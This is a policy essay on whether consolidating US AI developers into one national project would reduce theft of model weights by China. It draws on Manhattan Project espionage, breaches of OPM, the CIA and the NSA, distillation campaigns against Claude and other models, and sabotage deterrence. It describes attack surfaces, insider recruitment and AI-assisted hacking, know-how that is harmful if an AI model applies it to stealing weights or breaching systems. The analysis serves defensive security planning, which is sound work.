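If a foreign service had a 0.1% chance per year of recruiting any given employee, it would have about a 26% chance of recruiting at least one of 300 employees in a year, and about a 63% chance with 1,000 employees. (The 0.1% is another invented figure, and the calculation again treats the cases as independent.) But most employees don't need access to the weights. If the large project gave access to only 100 people, the chance of recruiting one of them would be under 10%. The companies could restrict access too, so the number of people who can reach the weights matters more than the total number of employees. A crash programme would find it difficult to restrict access, because it would be hiring quickly and under pressure to let new staff get to work.

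Hadshar's example also combines two decisions, merging the labs and spending much more on AI. If the government put the same money into three separate labs, they might have 1,000 staff between them and three security systems, so the single project would again have the smaller attack surface. The size objection therefore counts against a merger only to the extent that the merger causes the growth. It may well do so, since a government willing to take over the industry to beat China would probably also pay for a much larger effort, and Congress might find one national project easier to fund than three private companies. If the government instead shut down all but the leading company without expanding it, there would be fewer targets and fewer people.

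## How well have governments kept secrets from foreign states?

So far we have assumed that the single project would be no more secure than a typical AI company. Most people who favour a merger expect it to be much more secure, because they expect the government to run or supervise its defences. Governments have had far more practice than companies at keeping secrets from foreign states, but their results vary a great deal. The Manhattan Project, the usual precedent for a national AI project, lost its bomb design to the Soviet Union before it had tested a bomb.

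### What a government can add

A government can find out more about its staff than a company can. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), applicants for a US security clearance fill in a form about their debts, past relationships and foreign contacts, so that investigators can judge whether anyone has leverage over them. Investigators can check the answers against police and intelligence records that private employers can't see, and lying on the form is a crime.

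The government also has more ways than a company to deal with suspects. A company can dismiss a suspect, who can then join a competitor. In February 1943, for example, government security officers learned that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at Berkeley. They put the physicists under surveillance and, where possible, drafted them into the military, which could post them away from secret work. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), an official history from the US Department of Energy, describes this and several similar cases.

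Intelligence services can monitor foreign spies as well as the staff who have access to secrets. In a programme called Venona, US Army codebreakers decrypted Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s, which led investigators to the most damaging of the atomic spies. No company could have done this. But such intelligence is hard to use. Venona also pointed to a second Los Alamos scientist, but the government dropped the case against him because it would not reveal the programme in open court.

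Finally, a government project would be free of commercial pressure. Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, guesses that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind rivals that didn't, whereas a single national project would have only foreign rivals. However, Ladish argues for government help with security, which doesn't require a merger.

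The US government had nearly all of these advantages in the 1940s.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was an American programme with British and Canadian partners. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts its peak workforce at 125,310, but estimates that about half a million people worked on it during the war, because so many left and had to be replaced. At Hanford, in Washington state, where reactors made plutonium, an average of 20% of the construction workers left each month. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the form of uranium that can power a bomb. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the weapons with at most a couple of thousand people. Universities in New York, Chicago and Berkeley and a laboratory at Chalk River in Canada did further work.

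The army's main defence was compartmentalisation, which meant telling people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. Many never learned that they were working on a bomb. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, counts roughly 200,000 participants in the three countries, of whom only a few hundred could have told the Soviet Union much of importance. Security officers read mail and listened to phone calls. They investigated over 1,500 leaks, mostly careless talk, and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). An army report of December 1945, quoted in Batvinis's *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014), described the project as "more drastically guarded than any other highly secret war development".

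These measures worked against Germany and Japan. German physicists heard rumours and suspected a project existed, but no German or Japanese spy got inside. The Soviet Union had several spies inside, and security officers caught none of those at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*).

Klaus Fuchs did the most damage. He was a German-born physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, where he began passing secrets in 1941 while working on British atomic research. In 1944 he moved to New York to work on gaseous diffusion, which proved by far the best way of separating uranium, and that August he moved to Los Alamos. He gave his handlers detailed figures from both places and, in June 1945, a full description of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeezed a plutonium core until a chain reaction took hold.

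Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944, when he was 19. He supplied less than Fuchs, but his material on implosion let the Soviets check what Fuchs had given them. David Greenglass, an army machinist, worked on moulds for the explosive charges. He handed over sketches of them, a diagram of the bomb and a list of colleagues who might be willing to spy. He had no scientific training and couldn't supply a formula the Soviets asked for. All three were at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about each other.

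Less evidence survives about George Koval, an American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge, then to a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium for the device that triggered the bomb. He monitored radiation safety, a job that took him into much of both sites. Two British-sponsored physicists, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, spied from the Canadian part of the project. May gave a Soviet officer samples of uranium.

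All of these failures came from insiders, some of whom were admitted on the strength of a partner's vetting. Fuchs, May and Pontecorvo joined through the British, who vouched for them in writing. The Americans made no enquiries of their own because Britain was a sovereign country. British officials had known since 1941 that German secret-police reports called Fuchs a communist, but had no way to check them. A merged AI project would face a similar risk because it would start with everyone each company had already hired. It would have to vet them again while trying to keep them at work.

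The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the biggest single cause of the lapses was probably the strain and urgency of a wartime partnership. The project had to hire tens of thousands of people too quickly to check them thoroughly. This weakens the claim that a state-run AI project would be under less pressure to cut corners. It would have no products to ship, but a government that merged its AI companies to beat China would also be in a hurry.

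Concentration both helped and hurt secrecy. Because of compartmentalisation, most workers knew too little to be useful to a spy, but the designers at Los Alamos had to share their ideas to make progress, so a few well-placed people there could learn nearly everything about the weapon. Fuchs also learned about the best process for enriching uranium, which he might not have done if separate organisations had worked on enrichment and weapon design and kept their results from each other.

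### How much time the spies saved

OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, and the 1951 congressional report puts the minimum at 18 months. William Laurence, a New York Times science writer who had visited Los Alamos during the war, thought the gain was at least three years and possibly ten.

Much of the time saved came from avoiding dead ends. The Americans built three uranium plants, each using a different process, because they didn't know which would work best. Fuchs's information on gaseous diffusion spared the Soviet Union from repeating the comparison. But Soviet scientists couldn't be sure that his reports were reliable, so they redid the work. Wellerstein therefore thinks the time saved is very hard to measure. He adds that most of the work of making a bomb is producing the uranium or plutonium, and the Soviet Union largely had to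 work out how to do that for itself. This makes Laurence's upper figure hard to believe.

### What alerted the Soviet Union

Soviet intelligence learned of British and American interest in an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, so the project's creation was not what first drew Soviet attention to the bomb. If it had been, that would be good evidence that centralising provokes theft. The likely source was John Cairncross, though he later denied it. He was private secretary to a British official with access to discussions of the MAUD Report, in which a scientific committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, sent a similar warning at around the same time.

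The second alert came from a Soviet physicist, Georgii Flyorov. He noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics, correctly inferred that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The secrecy that alerted him had begun before the work was centralised. Several competing organisations would have revealed themselves just as easily if they had all stopped publishing.

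The reports didn't immediately persuade Moscow. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a plot to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. Stalin approved only a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. In 1944 its scientific director, Kurchatov, wrote to Beria about the "colossal development of this work abroad" and pleaded for more support. Stalin ordered a crash programme only in August 1945, after the US bombed Hiroshima.

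Soviet spies took the project seriously much earlier. They gave it the codename ENORMOZ ("enormous"), and Moscow pressed its officers in the US to recruit people inside. On 2 October 1944, three days after an instruction from Beria, his colleague Merkulov told him that the intelligence service was still trying to learn more about uranium work abroad (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944). So the Soviet Union worked hard to penetrate the project once it existed, but nobody can say how much less it would have tried if the Americans had split the same work among several organisations.

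### A bomb design and a file of weights

Even with a full description of the plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union needed four years to test one, because it first had to build an industry. The physicist Rudolf Peierls described the effort in his 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for the New York Review of Books. The programme needed uranium from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, factories to process it, and large quantities of very pure graphite. Its first plutonium-producing reactor started up only in June 1948.

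The 12 to 18 months that espionage saved the Soviet Union in building the bomb is a poor guide to how much time stolen model weights would save, because weights are the finished product. The nearest equivalent in 1945 would have been stealing a working bomb and a machine that could duplicate it. Chips would limit how many copies of the model a state could run, much as uranium limited how many bombs the Soviet Union could build, but China already has many chips.

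Weights are easier to protect in another respect. Fuchs could carry important ideas in his head, and his courier could carry the rest in a packet of papers. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, so a thief has to copy them through a machine that the defender can monitor or restrict. Algorithmic insights are much more like what Fuchs stole, so the Manhattan Project is a better precedent for their loss than for the loss of weights.

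The Soviet Union also had advantages that China probably lacks. It was an American ally at the time, and most of its sources volunteered because they believed in communism. OSTI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept Soviet agents out when there were so many sympathisers. China would have to rely more on money, pressure on relatives and long-term infiltration. But China can also hack into computers remotely, which the Soviet Union couldn't do in the 1940s.

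### Modern thefts from governments

In the best-known modern case, intruders broke into the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held the files of people who had applied for security clearances. The government revealed the breach in 2015, and officials linked the intruders to China. They entered over the network with a contractor's login and, according to Ladish, took 22 million records and many fingerprints. Keeping the files in one agency clearly made the breach worse, because it exposed the private details of millions of people at once. The CIA kept its files elsewhere, but Ladish says this also exposed its officers, because China could look for supposed diplomats whose records were missing from OPM. The stolen files could also help China decide whom to approach in a national AI project, since many of the project's cleared staff would be in them.

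The F-35 fighter was a single programme, but it was vulnerable because its designs were on many companies' computers. Ladish explains that Chinese hackers got into some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft and used that access to reach others. The US had spent more than $50 billion on the F-35's intellectual property alone, so the government had strong reason to protect it. A single AI project that relied on outside companies for its cloud services, chips and buildings could have the same problem.

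Intruders have also entered government systems through suppliers. In 2020 Russia infiltrated US agencies through software from SolarWinds. Lyngaas (2025), in *Chinese hackers breach US software and law firms amid trade fight*, reports that the security firm Mandiant compared a more recent Chinese hacking campaign to the SolarWinds breach in severity. In some cases the hackers had stayed in American corporate networks undetected for over a year. They also stole technology companies' software and searched it for new flaws, which helped them get further into other networks.

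The leaks of American hacking tools in 2016 and 2017 are closer to weight theft, because the thieves took files that other people could use immediately. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. There is still no public explanation of how the group got them, so an insider could have taken them or someone could have broken into a network. Two worldwide cyberattacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, used one of the leaked tools. Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

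The CIA case was an insider theft. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the agency's hacking tools, and a jury later convicted a former CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, of stealing them. A CIA task force found that the thief had taken at least 180 gigabytes of data, and possibly as much as 34 terabytes. The system that held the data didn't monitor users' activity, and the agency discovered the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year after the theft. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known. It also found that the unit, which faced no commercial pressure, had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems. Keeping the tools together made the loss worse because one person could reach so much of the collection.

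The CIA also lost more than a dozen sources in China, which killed or imprisoned them over two years from 2010. Years later, the agency still couldn't explain the loss. Some investigators blamed a mole, while others thought China had hacked the system the agency used to communicate with its sources, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *China Crippled U.S. Spying by Killing Informants* (2017). If China did hack it, putting many sources on one system made the loss much larger.

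In the latest case, the New York Times reported on 4 December 2026 that hackers linked to China had most likely breached systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. According to Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool*, the CIA system was unclassified and helped analysts work with openly available information. The FBI system was its National Crime Information Center. It is unclear how serious the breaches were, and none of the agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible.

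China-linked hackers likely breached the networks of US agencies such as the FBI and CIA using Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released for cyber defence. Artex typically tries known flaws that the target hasn't fixed, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*, so poor maintenance would be a likelier cause than exceptional skill. Concentration doesn't seem to have mattered much. The agencies ran separate systems, but separation is less of an obstacle to a tool that can attack many organisations in quick succession.

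The breaches say little about the classified, isolated networks on which a national project would presumably keep its weights. They do count against any general assumption that government networks are secure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian agencies, has lost staff to job cuts and has gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The Financial Times published its criticism of security at OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day. (Anthropic said that RAND had made those assessments without access to its systems.)

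### Secrets that held

The hydrogen bomb is one of the better-documented successes. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Fuchs attended a conference about it at Los Alamos and reported what he heard to the Soviet Union. But the ideas discussed there were misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. The Americans seem to have kept their working design secret. They tested it in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb with similar features in 1955, after its own scientists had worked out how to build one. Good security delayed the Soviet Union by a few years at most, because it couldn't stop other physicists from having the same idea. Security would be more useful for protecting model weights, because a rival can't reproduce them just by having the same idea.

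Britain kept its reading of German ciphers at Bletchley Park secret from Germany throughout the war, although thousands of people worked there. The Soviet Union, then an ally, learned of it because John Cairncross worked there for a time and passed decrypted messages to Moscow. Sympathisers inside the atomic bomb project likewise gave the Soviet Union secrets that were kept from Germany.

Cryptographic keys resemble weights more closely, because a copy of a key works as well as the original. John Walker, who worked at the US Navy's Atlantic submarine headquarters, sold the navy's keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years with the help of relatives and a friend. The FBI arrested him in 1985 after his former wife reported him. The navy changed its keys regularly, so the Soviet Union needed a steady supply from him, whereas a stolen model keeps working without further deliveries.

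The US Air Force flew its first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988. The aircraft operated from a remote base in Nevada, and few people knew about it. The air force clearly kept it secret from the public. It's much harder to establish what Soviet intelligence knew, and the same problem applies to nearly every apparent success in keeping secrets from foreign states.

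### The cases nobody hears about

Governments seldom announce that a secret has held, because they would have to reveal that it exists. The public record therefore exaggerates how often they fail. Suppose a government runs 50 secret programmes and foreign states get into ten of them. If half of those thefts become public, along with only two of the 40 successes, outsiders will see five failures and two successes. They might conclude that about 70% of secret programmes fail, when the true figure is 20%. (The numbers are invented.)

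Undetected thefts bias the record the other way, by making governments look better at keeping secrets than they were. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that an internal history of the Manhattan Project from 1944 claimed prompt action had stopped spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. By 1951 a congressional committee had listed four people who had betrayed atomic secrets. Hall's name became public only in the 1990s and Koval's role only in the 2000s, and *Oscar Seborer*, a Los Alamos paper written 75 years after the war, examines another suspect. Some sources are still known only by their codenames. In 1944 a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and even Soviet intelligence never found out who he was.

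The 1951 report also stated that nobody was known to have breached the American nuclear programme since mid-1946. This may well be true, and if so, it suggests that careful peacetime vetting works better than wartime hiring. But the 1944 history had made a similar claim about the years when Fuchs was spying. A more recent reason for caution is that, according to Ladish, most of the targets listed in leaked NSA records have never appeared in public reports of attacks.

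Comparing governments with companies is harder still, because the two haven't faced the same attacks. Foreign services have spent decades trying to get into the CIA and the NSA, but have wanted AI companies' weights for only a few years. A company with fewer known losses may have better defences, or attackers may not have tried as hard yet. The cases are more useful as a guide to which protections a project would need. A national project that stored its weights on a system like the one Schulte copied from could lose them without noticing, even if the government had vetted its staff carefully.

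## Would a single project attract a more determined attack?

Good defences make the weights harder to steal, but a state that wants them badly enough may make the extra effort. If a merger led China to make American AI a top-priority target, RAND's ratings suggest about twice as many methods of attack would be very likely to work, which could undo much of the benefit of having fewer targets and better security. Forethought thinks a merger might change China's priorities in this way, for several reasons that depend on quite different facts.

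### Why China might try harder

A single project may have a better model to steal. Forethought expects that pooling all Western computing power would speed up development. Suppose the leading company has 40% of the chips that American developers use for training, and that the computing power behind the best models normally doubles every six months (both figures are invented). A project with all the chips could train with 2.5 times as much computing power, equal to about eight months of normal growth. That would extend the American lead over China from Amodei's figure of six to 12 months to between 14 and 20 months, so a thief would gain about eight more months of progress from one theft.

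The merged project might also be slower. Forethought mentions bureaucracy and reduced innovation, and one commenter on the post thought centralising would slow progress massively. They cited nuclear fusion, where many small projects made quick progress in the 1960s until funding went to one very large reactor design. Another commenter replied that fusion had probably needed better magnets and materials all along. If a merger did slow development, there would be less to steal on any given date.

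A merger might also change what China believes about AI. Davidson thinks China would react to the US government's decision itself to pool everything and build AGI as soon as possible. China could draw conclusions from what American officials are prepared to do without reading their classified assessments of AI, much as the Soviet Union did when American physicists stopped publishing.

A merger might also leave China with fewer other ways to keep up. A state that expects to lose the race to AGI has more reason to risk an expensive theft that might fail than one that expects to build AGI first or soon after its rival. Hadshar made this point to a commenter who couldn't see why making weights harder to steal would make China keener to steal them. She agreed that difficulty discourages everyone, all else being equal. But she thought it would discourage China less than others, because China is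 more capable and has stronger reasons to steal, and because a merger might reduce its chance of reaching AGI first without stealing. However, Forethought notes that China might respond to a merger by centralising its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the US, and it would then have less need to steal.

Finally, the attack may come earlier. A merger would probably take months of negotiation and legislation, mostly in public. China could use those months to place agents in the companies or hide in their networks, and the merger would bring both into the new project before its defences were finished. The same commenter doubted that early attacks matter much, because stealing a model that is neither dangerous nor able to speed up AI research does little harm. Hadshar accepted that the models would be weaker, but wasn't confident that strong security would be in place before they became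 dangerous. Since that exchange in 2024, Claude models have broken into real computer systems during tests, so the weakness of early models is less reassuring now. An intruder who got in early could also wait for better models.

### The same model at an earlier date

The main objection, raised by another commenter, is that Forethought's argument seems to fix a date and then compare a more capable single project with several less capable companies. Nearly all the risks depend on how capable the model is rather than on the year, so the fair comparison is between a single project that reaches some level of capability sooner and several companies that reach it later. At that level, the weights are worth the same to a thief in both cases, but the single project protects them better, so theft is less likely. The commenter accepted that a merger might also bring AGI sooner, but wanted to consider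 that effect separately.

The argument that a single project would attract a more determined attack because its model would be better mostly fails if the companies would have trained the same model a year later, since China would have wanted to steal it then.

But an earlier date can affect theft even when capability is the same. Suppose the companies would reach a certain level in January 2030 and a merged project would reach it in July 2029. The project would have six months less to vet staff and replace untrustworthy hardware, and RAND thought some of the measures for SL5 might take around five years to develop. China would also have had six months less to improve its own models, so the American model would be further ahead of them and more useful to steal. (Both effects reverse if the merger slows development. Another participant in the discussion thought a single project would find it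 easier to pause and investigate a warning sign, and a pause would also give the security team time to catch up.)

Davidson replied that his argument had never depended on capability alone. He expected China to try much harder if the government centralised than if private companies developed the same capabilities. The commenter thought this could mean that China might judge the importance of AI more by how the US behaves than by what the models can do, or that it might want to match the US for the sake of competing. The commenter found both readings plausible but preferred the word "motivation" because neither appealed to China's rational self-interest.

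Self-interest may explain more than the commenter allowed. The value of the weights to China depends partly on how the US uses them. If a company sells access to a model worldwide, a country without an equivalent mostly loses money. But that country may be in danger if a rival government reserves the same model for its army and intelligence services. Stealing the model would reduce the danger, so a perfectly rational state would try harder to steal the same file. A state can also rationally learn from what a rival does, because the US government might have seen tests of its models that China hadn't.

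So Davidson's argument holds despite the objection, but its strength depends on how much a merger would change China's beliefs. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry accused the US of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly" in AI, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. If Chinese officials mean this, they already believe much of what a merger is supposed to signal.

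To use invented figures, suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that the US intends to dominate through AI, and that a merger is three times as likely if the US has that intention as if it doesn't. Seeing a merger should then raise China's estimate to about 82% (1.8 ÷ 2.2). If the estimate was already 90%, it would rise only to about 96%. But a ministry's public complaints aren't a reliable guide to what the leadership believes. A merger would also be much stronger evidence of American intentions than a speech, since the government would have to give up a great deal to carry it out.

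The signal would also depend on the project's purpose. The commenter who raised the capability objection noted that the US might centralise to make AI safe rather than to beat China. Hadshar agreed that this would matter but thought a safety motive much less likely, because there was already so much talk of beating China. The proposal that reached Congress in 2024 was about winning a race.

Even if the project's purpose really was safety, the US would also have to convince China of that, and the weights would be just as useful to an army. An announcement would do little to convince China. Slowing down in a way that China could check would be more persuasive, because a country trying to dominate would be reluctant to do it. According to Xinhua, the US and Chinese leaders have agreed to hold government talks on AI, so the US would at least have a place to explain the project's purpose.

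### How hard is China already trying?

A merger can only increase China's effort if China isn't already trying about as hard as it can. Suppose that, with defences held fixed, China has a 30% chance of getting the weights with a standard effort and a 70% chance with a top-priority effort. If there is a 20% chance that American AI is already a top-priority target, the overall risk of theft today is 38%. A merger that made American AI a top-priority target for certain would raise the risk to 70%, an increase of 32 percentage points. If there is already an 80% chance, today's risk is 62% and the merger would add only eight points. So the more likely it is that American AI is already a top-priority target, the weaker provocation is as an argument against merging.

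There is no public list of Chinese intelligence targets, so the best public evidence of how much China wants American models concerns distillation. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies had sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words). In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies call this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

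Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (more than 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

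China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Both sides have interests here. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites the campaigns to support the chip export controls it already favoured. Still, its account is quite specific. It says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and the Chinese ministry defended the practice more than it disputed the numbers.

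Even if every detail is right, this evidence is mostly about companies. It shows that Chinese developers badly want the capabilities of American models. The agencies judged that the government likely knew, which is a much weaker claim than that it gave the orders. It doesn't follow that China's intelligence services have assigned 1,000 people to stealing weights, the number in RAND's description of a top-priority operation.

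The MiniMax episode might suggest that they haven't tried to steal weights, or haven't succeeded. A company with a stolen copy of the new Claude would have had little reason to collect its answers through fake accounts. But an intelligence service might keep stolen weights to itself, both to protect its source and because a company that used them openly might give the theft away. So the episode is decent evidence that MiniMax didn't have the weights, but only weak evidence that the Chinese state didn't.

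From this record, I think American AI is already an important target for Chinese intelligence, but China is probably not yet putting as much effort into it as it could. A merger could therefore still prompt a more determined attack, though the possible increase is smaller than it was in 2024, when Forethought made the argument. The limit on a state's effort can also change, because it depends largely on how many skilled people the state can spare, and AI that does part of their work lets the same people attempt more.

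### If the project stopped selling access

Distillation also matters because it lets China benefit from American models without stealing them. Forethought points out that a single project would have no Western competitors, so it wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up. If it didn't sell access to those systems, China couldn't distil them.

A state that steals a model's weights gains the difference between their value and the value of its next best option. To use invented numbers, suppose the weights are worth 100 points to China. If distillation gets China 60 points' worth of the same abilities, stealing the weights adds 40. If the project closes off access to the model and China can get only 30 points' worth by its own efforts, stealing them adds 70. The incentive rises by three-quarters although the model hasn't changed. This is another answer to the fixed-capability objection,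 which assumes that equally capable models are equally worth stealing. That is true only if the thief's other options stay the same.

The size of the effect depends on how well distillation substitutes for stealing weights. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted produced 1,000 tokens of useful text, they would total 16 billion tokens. Pre-training a large model might take 15 trillion, about 1,000 times as many. So distillation on this scale can improve a model's reasoning or coding, which is what Anthropic says the companies were after, but the companies still have to train a good model first, whereas stealing weights would let them skip both steps.

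Distillation also keeps the copier behind. A company can't distil a model until it can get access to it, and the developer may have been using the model internally for months by then. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in September, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". A thief with access to the developer's network could take a model on the day it was finished. If American developers kept their best models private for longer, distillation would become a worse substitute for theft even without a merger.

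A single project may be unlikely to close off its models completely. Hadshar suggested that a monopoly could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best for itself. Chinese companies could then keep distilling, but only from models well behind the frontier, so the incentive to steal the best weights would rise less than in the example. Under Forethought's Pre-Training Project, several companies would compete to sell products based on the same model, so distillation might continue much as before.

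Closing the project would strengthen the motive for theft, but it would also make theft harder, because a project with no customers could isolate its weights. The better defence would almost certainly outweigh the stronger motive for a criminal group, but this is much less clear for China, because RAND's experts didn't expect isolation alone to stop a top-priority operation.

Ending distillation might not directly lead to more theft. Companies distil models, but the people most capable of stealing weights from an isolated network work for the state. The companies would first have to persuade the government to help them, or the government would have to decide for itself that the companies had fallen too far behind. Either seems plausible in a country whose government treats AI as a national priority, but it could take a while.

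Separate companies could create the same pressure by restricting access to their models. Anthropic already doesn't sell Claude in China, and the September advisory recommends stricter identity checks and sending suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. If these measures worked, China would lose its substitute for stealing weights whether or not the US merged its developers. This pressure therefore counts against a merger only to the extent that closing the single project would cut off more access.

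### From theft to sabotage

A state that can't steal a rival's model may try to stop the rival from building one. Forethought warns that centralising might provoke China into slowing the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, is the best-known account of this danger. They argue that if one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt before it could succeed. The rivals might start with spying and covert interference with training, then move to open cyberattacks or even physical attacks on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter states from trying.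 They criticise proposals for an AI Manhattan Project partly because rivals would notice the project and respond.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and states have not agreed on a point at which sabotage would be justified. They also can't see clearly how far a rival has got, or be sure that an attack would set it back for long. These are good reasons to doubt that the threat would work, but weaker reasons to expect that no state would attempt sabotage, since one that overestimated a rival's lead might attack too early.

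Splitting development among several similar companies makes theft easier and sabotage harder, because a thief needs to succeed against only one of them, while a saboteur who wants to stop American progress has to disrupt them all. In Scher's example, three companies each face an independent 50% risk, so a thief would succeed 87.5% of the time and a saboteur would stop all three 12.5% of the time. Merging them into a single project with the same defences would lower the thief's chance of success and raise the saboteur's, both to 50%. The saboteur's chance would rise less if the three companies already depended on the same suppliers, because a blockade of Taiwan, for instance, would hurt all of them whether or not they had merged.

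Defences against theft only partly protect against sabotage. A limit on how fast data can leave a building makes the weights harder to copy but does nothing to protect the power lines. But sabotage delays the rival without giving the attacker a model, and an open attack on American data centres could start a war. As long as China thinks it has a reasonable chance of stealing the weights quietly, it has good reason to prefer theft. Even if it turned to sabotage, it would have reason to keep trying to get inside the project, to learn how far the project had got and whether its attacks were working.

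## How much damage would a stolen model do?

A merger could change the risk even if it left the chance of theft unchanged, because a theft from a single project might do more or less harm than a theft from one of several companies. The harm depends on what the thief wants the model for, how many chips the thief has, and how soon the thief could have trained an equally good model itself.

### What a thief can do with the files

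A thief can start using the model almost immediately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that whoever holds the weights can run and adapt the model without further research. An intelligence service could use the model to find flaws in foreign software or sort intercepted messages, without the developer's safeguards.

A state could also train the stolen model further, for example on secret military data, for a small fraction of what pre-training cost. It could use the model to train smaller ones that suit its own chips, without the account bans that hinder distillation through an API. It could also learn some of the developer's algorithmic insights from the weights.

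A capable model can also help with AI research by writing code and running experiments. This may turn out to be its most valuable use, because the benefit carries over to the models the thief trains later.

A state that steals a model doesn't get chips or the model's developers, who know what they tried and what they plan to do next.

### How many copies China could run

China is short of AI chips. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the US has received 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 and China about 10%, even counting the chips China makes itself. An earlier estimate, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), was 75% for the US and 15% for China.

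Analysts usually measure a country's stock of AI computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about two million, though the smuggling figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives about 2.7 million from counting chips and 2.8 million from a rougher estimate of how much computing power China's AI work requires. The chip count includes Western cloud services used by Chinese customers, which would be a poor place to run stolen weights because the provider might notice.

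The model in the earlier example has one trillion weights and takes up one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs 13 H100s just to hold the weights, and perhaps 16 to leave enough memory to run it. If the Chinese government took control of 200,000 H100s, a tenth of a stock of two million, it could run 12,500 copies. If each copy handled 20 tasks at once (an invented figure), they could work on 250,000 tasks in parallel.

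China could run enough copies of a stolen model for espionage, but they would help it much less in matching the US economy or American AI research. RAND's top-priority operation involves 1,000 people, so even a few hundred copies that could do skilled hacking would be a large addition. But OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, which is nearly as much as the estimated total for China. China could therefore run far fewer copies of the model than the US could.

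H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure because they count only calculations per second, while running a large model also depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw calculating power grew 2.6 times. A country that has to rely on older or weaker chips may benefit less from this growth.

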